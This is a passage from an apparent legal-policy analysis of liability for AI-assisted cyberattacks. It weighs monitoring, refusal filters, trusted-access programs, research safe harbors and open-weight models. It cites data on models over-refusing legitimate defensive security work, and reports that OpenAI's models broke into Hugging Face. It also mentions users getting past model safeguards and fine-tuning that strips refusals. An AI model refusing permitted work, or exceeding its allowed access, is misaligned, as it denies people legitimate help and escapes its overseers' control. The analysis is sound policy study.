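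Requiring logs would address the weakness that made strict liability fail in the earlier calculation. If every provider had to keep basic records of use, whether or not it monitored, victims would have the same evidence either way and the provider would gain nothing by looking away. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures also consider extra damages against a developer that harmed someone and failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or failed to hire independent investigators. When only a quarter of victims could prove their claims, a provider under strict liability saved $10 million by not monitoring. If the law doubled the damages for providers that failed to investigate, that provider would owe $50 million without monitoring, so it would choose to monitor at $35 million. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough for the most dangerous models,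 and would also give outsiders the legal power to check developers' work in advance.

Legislators could instead reward providers for submitting to those checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield developers that join a private oversight system from tort claims over users' misuse, but not from claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws. With full immunity, a provider would owe nothing for the reviewers' mistakes, as in the table. The proposal's alternative, a presumption in the developer's favor that a plaintiff can rebut, is better because the hospital could still win in version B by producing the ransom note that the reviewer had read.

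Whichever reward or penalty a legislature chooses, the auditors should test the monitoring themselves, not just read the provider's description of it. They could open 50 accounts, use them to stage attacks on their own computers, and record how many the provider caught, how quickly, and what its reviewers did with the flags. This would let them estimate how many attackers the provider misses, a figure no provider now publishes, without reading any real customer's conversations.

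## What liability does to defensive security research

A provider could score well on an audit of missed attackers by refusing every request that resembles an attack, but it would also refuse many requests from defenders. Defensive research, meaning authorized or good-faith work to find and fix security flaws, uses the same techniques and much of the same vocabulary as crime.

### Why the two requests look alike

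Suppose a hospital technician finds a strange program on a server and asks a model how the program restarts after a reboot. The technician has to know this to remove it, but a criminal writing such a program could ask exactly the same question. Testing a flaw is similar, because a working demonstration that persuades the software's maker to fix the flaw quickly also gives an attacker a way in.

Sandra Joyce of Google told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that the company had used AI for years to find and fix flaws, and had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Hendrix (2026) transcribed the hearing in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

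A defender differs from an attacker in having the computer owner's permission, but the provider seldom knows whether a user has it. Every filter will therefore block some defenders and let some attackers through, and the provider has to choose how many of each.

### The price of a stricter filter

An invented example shows how liability changes that choice. A provider is considering a stricter filter that would stop 10 more misusers a year, each of whom would cause $1 million of harm. The filter would also block another 300 honest researchers. Each researcher pays the provider $5,000 a year and does work worth $100,000 to other people, such as finding a flaw before criminals do.

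Under strict liability, the stricter filter saves the provider $10 million in damages and costs it $1.5 million in lost fees, a net gain of $8.5 million. But society gives up $30 million of research to prevent $10 million of harm, a net loss of $20 million. The lost fees don't add to that loss, because the researchers keep the money. Strict liability was good at encouraging monitoring in the example of 100 misusing accounts, but here the same pressure makes the provider refuse too much.

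These figures are invented, and society would gain from the stricter filter if each researcher's work were worth less than about $33,000 to other people, or if most of the researchers could do it just as well with another model. But a strictly liable provider would adopt the filter in the original example as well as in these cases, because it doesn't gain from the research's value to other people.

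Under a negligence rule, a court would compare the $10 million of harm with the whole burden of the new filter, including the $30 million of lost research. Keeping the old filter would be reasonable, so the provider would owe nothing for the 10 attacks and would keep its fees.

This advantage of negligence, which Ramakrishnan emphasizes, depends on the provider trusting a jury to count the lost research, even though the hospital will be in the courtroom without the 300 researchers. If the provider sees more than a 15 percent chance that a jury will find it careless for keeping the old filter, its expected damages exceed $1.5 million and it will tighten the filter anyway. It faces no opposing legal pressure, since a researcher whom the model refuses usually has no legal claim, and neither do the people the research would have protected.

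A trusted-access program could improve on both filters. Suppose the provider adopts the stricter filter but exempts users who prove who they are and what they do. The checks cost $1 million a year, 240 of the 300 researchers pass, and one of the 10 misusers gets through with false papers. Society bears $1 million of harm, $6 million of lost research and $1 million for the checks. The total is $8 million, compared with $10 million under the old filter and $30 million under the stricter filter without exemptions.

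A strictly liable provider would still not offer the exemption. It would regain $1.2 million in fees, but it would spend $1 million on checks and owe $1 million for the misuser who got through. A safe harbor for providers that run such checks would remove the damages, so the exemption would earn the provider $200,000. Negligence law would also excuse a provider whose checks were reasonable, but if the provider saw more than a 20 percent chance that a jury would disagree, its expected damages would exceed the $200,000 gain. A statute can offer more certainty, but it has to make admitting honest researchers a condition of the safe harbor, because a provider could meet a requirement only to filter strictly by blocking all 300.

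### How often models refuse honest security work

The most detailed measurements come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the AI company Scale AI. They took 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. They examined answers from the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3, and counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the question or gave only generic advice.

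Overall, the models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The rates were highest for some of the most useful work:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

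The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. These words only partly explain the refusals. When Campbell and colleagues trained software to predict refusals, it did much better with a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning than with the suspicious words and claims of permission alone. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful material, and honest security work often resembles it.

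The models refused 21.8 percent of student requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned permission more often when they asked for riskier things, which could explain some of the gap. But when the researchers removed the claim and left the task unchanged, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate the claim with people trying to trick them. If so, other people's false claims have made models more likely to refuse honest testers who say they have permission.

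All three models date from 2024, and the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, so these percentages don't describe current products. More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. The best-known case followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. In a report quoted by The Stack, the company said its staff first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported the company's complaint that these systems "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face finished the work by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

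Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says Hugging Face's switch to open-weight models delayed the response. It argues that most organizations could not have switched because they lack Hugging Face's experience in running such models. Talos gives no refusal rates of its own, but it advises security teams to record how often their models refuse requests. Those records would also help a court assess how much a stricter filter would hinder defenders.

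Researchers made similar complaints in June 2026 about Fable, Anthropic's most capable widely available model at the time. One wrote that "even asking for a code review" set off its safeguards, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. Someone at an AI security startup told the article's reporter that a company should launch with safeguards that catch too many people and relax them later. That is reasonable for a model whose dangers nobody has measured yet, as long as the company does relax the safeguards.

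No court appears to have held a provider liable for a user's hacking, so damages awards did not cause these refusals. Providers had other reasons to be strict. In the same month, the US government placed export controls on Fable and the related Mythos model, partly because of a report that users could get around their safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Most of the pressure on providers is already to be strict, and liability for attacks would add to it.

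Better filters would reduce the conflict. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of the user's stated purpose. A provider would consider how much the answer contributes to an attack, how dangerous that attack is, how technically complex the work is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This would help the technician who has to remove a strange program. It cannot determine whether a provider should help someone enter a live network, because that help may be equally dangerous and useful whoever asks for it.

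### What AI-assisted defense has found and fixed

The most important number in the filter example is the value of the blocked research, and the best public evidence on it comes from Project Glasswing. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used the project to give selected partners early access to its Mythos model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

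By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and the maintainers had released fixes for 629. In May, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), it had reported 1,596 and knew of 97 fixes. The share fixed rose from 6 to 12 percent in just over five months, but more than 4,400 reported flaws still had no known fix.

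Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck judges the record much more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. The larger number is the better measure of what the project has fixed, though even it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and repaired in their own products, which outsiders cannot count.

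Garrity's other criticisms are harder to answer. The 94.2 percent covers only the findings that outside firms had checked, a sixth of the total, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic has also sent thousands of reports without that check, often because maintainers asked for them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and another six described real but minor ones. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of findings as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

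Other projects have had a larger share of their findings fixed. The security firm Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs reported in an AI-assisted effort and 466 accepted fixes, or 23 percent. KIberblick says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported from its own small program, and credits checking each one before sending it. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the projects differ in size and age, but they suggest skilled people are now scarcer than discoveries.

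This evidence supports some protection for defensive research, but not a very high value for each piece of it. An unconfirmed vulnerability report may take more of a volunteer's time than it is worth. A provider or court estimating the lost research in a real case should therefore count flaws fixed and intrusions stopped. It should also consider that people need models to write and test the fixes, so a filter that blocks this work makes the backlog longer.

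### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies try to escape the choice between filters by verifying some users. In late 2026 they offered five levels of access between them:

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialized security models |
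| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and development of attack tools |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI says individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check to get Daybreak Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government ID. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It asks organizations for their registration details and a statement that they have certain security controls. Applicants must also describe their work.

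The higher access levels require evidence of competence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets a testing firm qualify for Red Team Access with, for example, a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent client reference or work document. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

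#### Who is left out

Independent researchers can't apply for the higher levels at either company. Many of the people who report flaws for rewards work alone, so they can use the programs to analyze and confirm a flaw but can't use the strongest models for a full authorized attack. A firm founded six months ago by two excellent testers could also fail Anthropic's test for small firms, unless the firm had already been publicly credited with a flaw that one of them found.

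OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak to researchers in every region. People without a suitable ID, and researchers who use pseudonyms because their governments dislike their findings, may be unable or unwilling to apply anywhere.

Waiting for approval can also slow defenders. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has made Red Team reviews take longer. A hospital that applies after an attack has locked its screens may lose those two days, so it needs to enroll beforehand. Approved users can still run into refusals.

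Anthropic has started to offer some defensive results without direct access to the model through its Claude Security service. The service runs Mythos on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask the model for an attack. This suits a hospital's software supplier better than an independent tester, who needs to try things that nobody planned for.

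#### When a verified user attacks

Verification shows who a user is and perhaps where they work, but not whether a hospital has agreed to let them test its systems. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the scope of their permission. Neither company says it routinely checks with the owner of each target.

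Credentials don't guarantee honesty either. In December 2025, two American security professionals who could probably have passed an identity check pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks on several US companies. One had managed responses to intrusions, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims.

Both companies reserve the right to withdraw access, so they can cut off a verified user who attacks someone. Anthropic normally requires enrolled users to let it keep their data so it can monitor them for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. A verified attacker is also much easier to find, sue and prosecute than an anonymous one, which weakens one of the main reasons for making the provider pay. Under negligence, verifying the user would be good evidence of care, unless the provider had ignored warnings about that user. Under strict liability, the provider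 would have to pay even though it had verified the user, which would give it a reason to close the program.

### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

The law already protects some researchers from prosecution and lawsuits. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. It does not cover someone who finds a flaw in order to demand money for silence.

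The policy binds only federal prosecutors. A state can still bring charges under its own law, and a company can still sue. The department can also change the policy without asking Congress.

Copyright law has a separate exemption for good-faith security research. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress has granted the research exemption since 2015, but it expires unless it is renewed every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed it but rejected a new exemption for people who test AI models for problems such as bias. The Copyright Office had advised that closed accounts and providers' terms of use, which an exemption would not change, hindered this testing more than the ban on breaking locks did.

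Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy for that obstacle in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend those people's accounts. To stop criminals from using the protection against suspension as cover, an independent body such as a university could vet researchers beforehand, or the company could give reasons for each suspension and hear appeals. More than 350 researchers and others signed a letter supporting the idea.

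The response has been voluntary and uneven. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models and a system for sending each report to every affected company. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard promise of legal protection that companies can adopt for AI testing. Companies can still set their own terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, excludes researchers who live in countries under US sanctions.

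These measures protect security testers from legal action by a system's owner or the state, but they don't protect a provider whose model helped with the test. If a supposed researcher turns out to be a thief, the victim can still sue the provider, so the provider still has a reason to refuse researchers.

### A research exception for providers

The Budapest Convention exempts tools supplied for authorized testing from its criminal rules, and a statute on providers' civil liability could do something similar. In plain words, it might provide that a provider is not liable for harm merely because it helped a user with security work, if it proves that:

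1. It checked the user's identity and permission as carefully as the danger of the work required.
2. It limited its help to the work and the systems that the permission covered.
3. It monitored the account, kept records for a fixed period, and acted promptly on signs of an attack.
4. It offered access to individuals, small firms and foreign researchers on proof they could realistically obtain, and gave reasons and an appeal when it refused them.

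The protection would end once the provider knew of an attack or ignored clear evidence of one. The user would remain fully liable.

The required check should depend on what the user wants to do. A provider should not need proof of permission to explain a malicious program that a user has already found or to fix a flaw in the user's own code, because requiring it would slow defenders most during an intrusion. Before helping a user enter a live network, the provider should confirm permission with the network's owner, using contact details it found independently, because a letter from the user is easy to forge.

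The fourth condition addresses the failure in the filter example, where a provider profits by turning honest researchers away. It would be the hardest to enforce. A regulator could have testers with real but modest credentials apply for access, then compare their rejection rate with that of well-known firms. A provider would not have to give everyone the same access. It could let an independent researcher attack a copy of a system before allowing work on the original.

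Under this exception, victims would bear the loss when a user lied to get past a careful check. The hospital would get nothing from the provider, just as it would under negligence if a jury found the check reasonable. Under the exception, however, the provider would know the standard before deciding whom to help. Making the provider prove that it met the conditions is fair because it has the records.

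### The hospital case under a research exception

The exception would not protect the provider in version C if the model entered the hospital's live network. Nobody checked the gang's claim of authorization, so the provider fails the first condition. The hospital and the patient would still have to prove their case under whatever liability rule applied, but the provider could not defend itself by pointing out that honest testers make the same claim.

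If the gang had asked only for help reading a scan report, the provider would not have needed proof of permission. It would have kept its protection as long as it had met the other conditions and nothing in the conversation revealed the plan.

Suppose the provider had asked for proof and the gang had sent a forged letter with a phone number on it. A reviewer who called that number would have reached the gang. Calling the number on the hospital's website would have exposed the lie, so the letter alone would not be enough for work on a live network.

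The hardest case is a real tester whom the hospital hired and who then locked its systems for ransom. The hospital itself would have confirmed that the tester had permission, and the provider could not have known what the tester intended. The provider would be protected until the tester went beyond the agreed work, for example by starting to write a ransom note. If the monitoring flagged the note and the provider closed the account promptly, it would owe nothing for the attack. The hospital would have to sue the tester, whose identity it would know in this case.

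## Whether liability works when attackers can switch to open models

Closing the gang's account stops the attack only if the gang has no good substitute. It could download an open-weight model instead, and no reviewer would see its ransom note. Critics of liability therefore argue that holding hosted providers liable would move attacks to models nobody monitors. A writer in Lawfare interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer reserve AI's hacking abilities for honest users, and agrees that "the genie is out of the bottle".

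Supporters of liability reply that the best hosted models are still ahead of open ones, that many criminals use whatever is easiest, and that even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare.

### How much of the harm comes back

In the earlier example of 100 misusing accounts, monitoring with better review cost $7 million and stopped 80 accounts that would each have caused $1 million of harm. If 70 percent of those users switch to an open model and do 80 percent as much damage with it, about $45 million of that harm still occurs. Monitoring then prevents $35 million of harm, which is still five times its cost. It would stop being worthwhile only if more than 91 percent of the harm still occurred.

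Attackers' ability to switch to open models especially weakens the case for strict filters, which also block honest researchers. A gang has to learn to run an open model only once and can then sell its setup to others. Cisco Talos doubted that most defenders could switch so easily. If attackers can switch more easily than defenders, strict filters mainly hurt defenders.

A hosted provider could also dispute causation by arguing that closing the gang's account might only have led it to switch to an equally good open model. That argument gets stronger as open models improve.

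### How far behind open models are

Evaluators measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, whose makers keep the model files private, by finding the earlier closed model that did about as well on hacking tests. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar lag using GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

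Then, in December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI with a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. The two models did about equally well on three simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot had published its model's files in November, so criminals could download that level of ability about five months after it first appeared in a closed model.

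An average lag hides large differences between skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. But Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is better evidence of how the model would perform against a neglected hospital than against a well-defended bank.

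Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the same network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and would fill about 1.5 terabytes even if each parameter took only half a byte. Most criminals would have to rent machines or pay a company to run it, and that company could monitor them. This obstacle may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI systems within a year.

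The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Maintainers have fixed few of the flaws Anthropic reported, so five months looks too short for many volunteers. Fixes can also create risks when they become public before users receive them. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

### What attackers have been using

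The best-documented cases from 2025, including both Anthropic cases, involve hosted models. In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services while breaking into more than 600 firewalls.

Some attackers have already turned to open models. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two newer versions of WormGPT, the criminal chatbot, and found that one relied on xAI's hosted Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In November 2025, Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so a third party can sometimes observe the use of an open-weight model.

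There is much less evidence on what people do after a provider stops them. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The case involved propaganda rather than hacking, and OpenAI saw these signs only because the user came back to ChatGPT.

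No provider appears to publish a count of banned hackers who moved to other models, and none could produce a reliable one, because each sees only its own users. If an account goes unused after a warning, its owner may have given up, opened another account or downloaded a model. Investigators usually learn that an attacker ran a private copy only when they find evidence in malware or police seize a server. Threat reports therefore overrepresent attacks that use hosted models, by an unknown amount. Companies that clean up after break-ins could provide a less biased sample by recording any traces of AI they find.

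### The case for open models

Supporters of open models want people to control the tools they depend on. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers can examine an attack without sending patient records to anyone, and a defense contractor can do the same without sharing secret designs. Both can adapt the model to their own systems and pay only for computing power. No provider can change the model, refuse a request or withdraw it during an emergency. Hospitals outside the United States have another reason to run their own models, because US export controls like those on Fable and Mythos could cut off their access to hosted ones.

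Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected older systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Researchers can also study an open model's inner workings, and AISI relies on such access for some of its safety work. Supporters of open models fear that liability for releasing them would let a few companies decide who may use the best defensive tools.

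They can also point to Metasploit, a free program for testing whether computer systems can be broken into, which both professionals and criminals have used since 2003. Few people now think publishing it was a mistake. But Metasploit takes skill to use, whereas a capable model supplies much of that skill.

The benefits and the danger of open models both come from the fact that nobody can take a model away from its users, whether they are a hospital or a criminal gang.

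### What a developer can do before release

A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes because it can trace the owners, and most of them want the repair. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who has copies, and a criminal would ignore a recall. The developer can remove the files from its own page and publish a safer version, but old copies will keep working.

Before release, the developer can test how much the model helps with hacking, both as it stands and after retraining to refuse less. Refusals alone offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and even if a model refuses often, someone can train the refusals away.

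Removing dangerous material from the training data is more thorough, because the model never learns some of the skills. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without such precautions. Even so, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5.

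A developer can also offer the model as a hosted service and watch how people use it before releasing the files. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the hosted version in late October and promised the files by November 4. About eleven days is too short to learn much, since Anthropic needed ten just to determine the extent of one espionage campaign. A developer that waited several months could also let defenders use the model before criminals had their own copies.

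### Three rules for harm after release

A legislature could protect open-weight developers from all liability once they have published a model. That would preserve the benefits of openness. But if hosted providers remained liable, a company could escape liability by publishing its model and giving up any ability to stop misuse.

Under negligence, a court would ask whether releasing the model was reasonable given what the developer knew, or should have known, at the time. The court would weigh the benefits to defenders against the danger the release added to what was already available. That added danger might be very small if an equally capable open model was already on the internet. The first company to release a model at a new level of capability would therefore have the hardest time defending its decision, and each release would make the next one at that level easier to defend.

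The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill has a special rule for open-weight releases. A frontier developer that publishes a model's files is liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from them, or from a model derived from them, for five years after release. The table compares the three rules, assuming that victims can prove which model the attackers used and that the law compensates their kind of loss:

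| Attack | No liability after release | Negligence at release | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, after a careful release | No | No | Probably not |
| One hospital, after a careless release | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A state's power grid in year three, after a careful release | No | No | Yes |
| The same attack in year six | No | No | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the bill's main rule, which also covers the release of models, has no time limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. A developer would argue that the special rule replaces the main one for open-weight models. That reading would treat open-weight releases more leniently even though they are harder to control. Victims would argue that they can rely on either rule. The special rule also uses the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines.

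Negligence is the best of the three for ordinary attacks, because it lets a court consider the value of openness. Strict liability is easier to justify for catastrophes, but a developer that gives its model away earns nothing from most of the people who benefit, so strict liability would probably lead it to stop publishing its most capable models.

### When someone else retrains the model

The gang may modify the model before using it. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, usually costs less than 1 percent of the original training, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). It can cheaply undo a model's safety training, sometimes by accident, while keeping most of the model's abilities. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to make the original developers reduce this risk, partly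 because so many different kinds of people modify models. They would regulate the modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules. They suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same test on both versions. If only the modified version fails, whoever modified it is probably at fault.

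That test works well for a bank's chatbot that starts giving bad advice after fine-tuning, but less well for hacking. Suppose the original model refuses to write ransomware and the fine-tuned version writes it. The person who fine-tuned the model removed the refusal, but the original developer supplied the skill and could foresee that removal. A court should therefore consider separately who gave the model the ability to write ransomware and who removed the refusal, and it could find both at fault.

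The person who removed the refusals may be the attacker, who can't be found, or a hobbyist who posts the modified model for free. The EU directive excludes software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably wouldn't cover the hobbyist. The Future of Life Institute's bill wouldn't either, because it covers only companies that have trained a model above its computing threshold. Ordinary negligence law could still apply, but few hobbyists could pay for a hospital's losses.

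### Judgments against foreign developers

The strongest open-weight models in these tests came from Chinese companies. An American victim suing one of them would first have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over the company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear a worker's suit against the British maker of a machine that had injured him, because the company had not aimed its business at that state. Posting model files for anyone to download might not be enough either. The victim would have a stronger argument for jurisdiction if the company sold access to customers in the victim's state.

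A victim who wins in a US court then has to collect the money. The court can seize the developer's money and property in the United States, including payments that American customers owe it. To reach assets in China, the victim needs a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments, but its courts can enforce an American judgment if American courts would enforce a Chinese one. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment this way in 2017. A $20 million award against a leading AI company would be much harder to enforce.

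A European patient may be able to sue someone in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign providers of the most capable models, including open ones, to appoint a representative there, and the product directive lets victims sue a foreign manufacturer's authorized representative. But it is unsettled whether a representative appointed under the AI Act counts as an authorized representative under the directive, and a developer that ignores the AI Act may have no representative.

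If only American and European developers have to pay, strict liability could leave the release of open models to companies that Western courts can't reach. The Chinese government can regulate those in China, and AsiaOne reports that its draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. How far those controls would apply to general-purpose models will depend on the final text. An agreement between governments on testing models before release might be more effective than court judgments that can't be enforced.

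### The hospital case with a downloaded model

If the gang downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and runs it on its own machines, the differences between versions A, B and C disappear. The developer doesn't monitor the gang's use, review flagged activity or receive the false claim of authorization.

Under an intent rule, the developer wins unless it published the model to help criminals. Under negligence, the plaintiffs must show that the release was careless, for example because the developer never tested the model's hacking ability or ignored alarming results. Under a general rule of strict liability, they would not have to show carelessness, but they would still need to prove which model the gang used. The developer has no logs, so the proof would probably have to come from the gang's own computers.

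The hospital's prospects would be poor even with a sympathetic court. If it had a 10 percent chance of identifying the model, a 30 percent chance of then winning, and a 20 percent chance of collecting from a developer abroad, its $20 million claim would be worth $120,000 on average, before legal fees.

It would have a better chance if the gang had paid a cloud company to run the model. That company could have monitored the account, flagged the ransom note or asked for proof of permission, so the three versions would apply again, with the cloud company in the provider's place. The company would also have billing records and, quite possibly, assets in the hospital's country.
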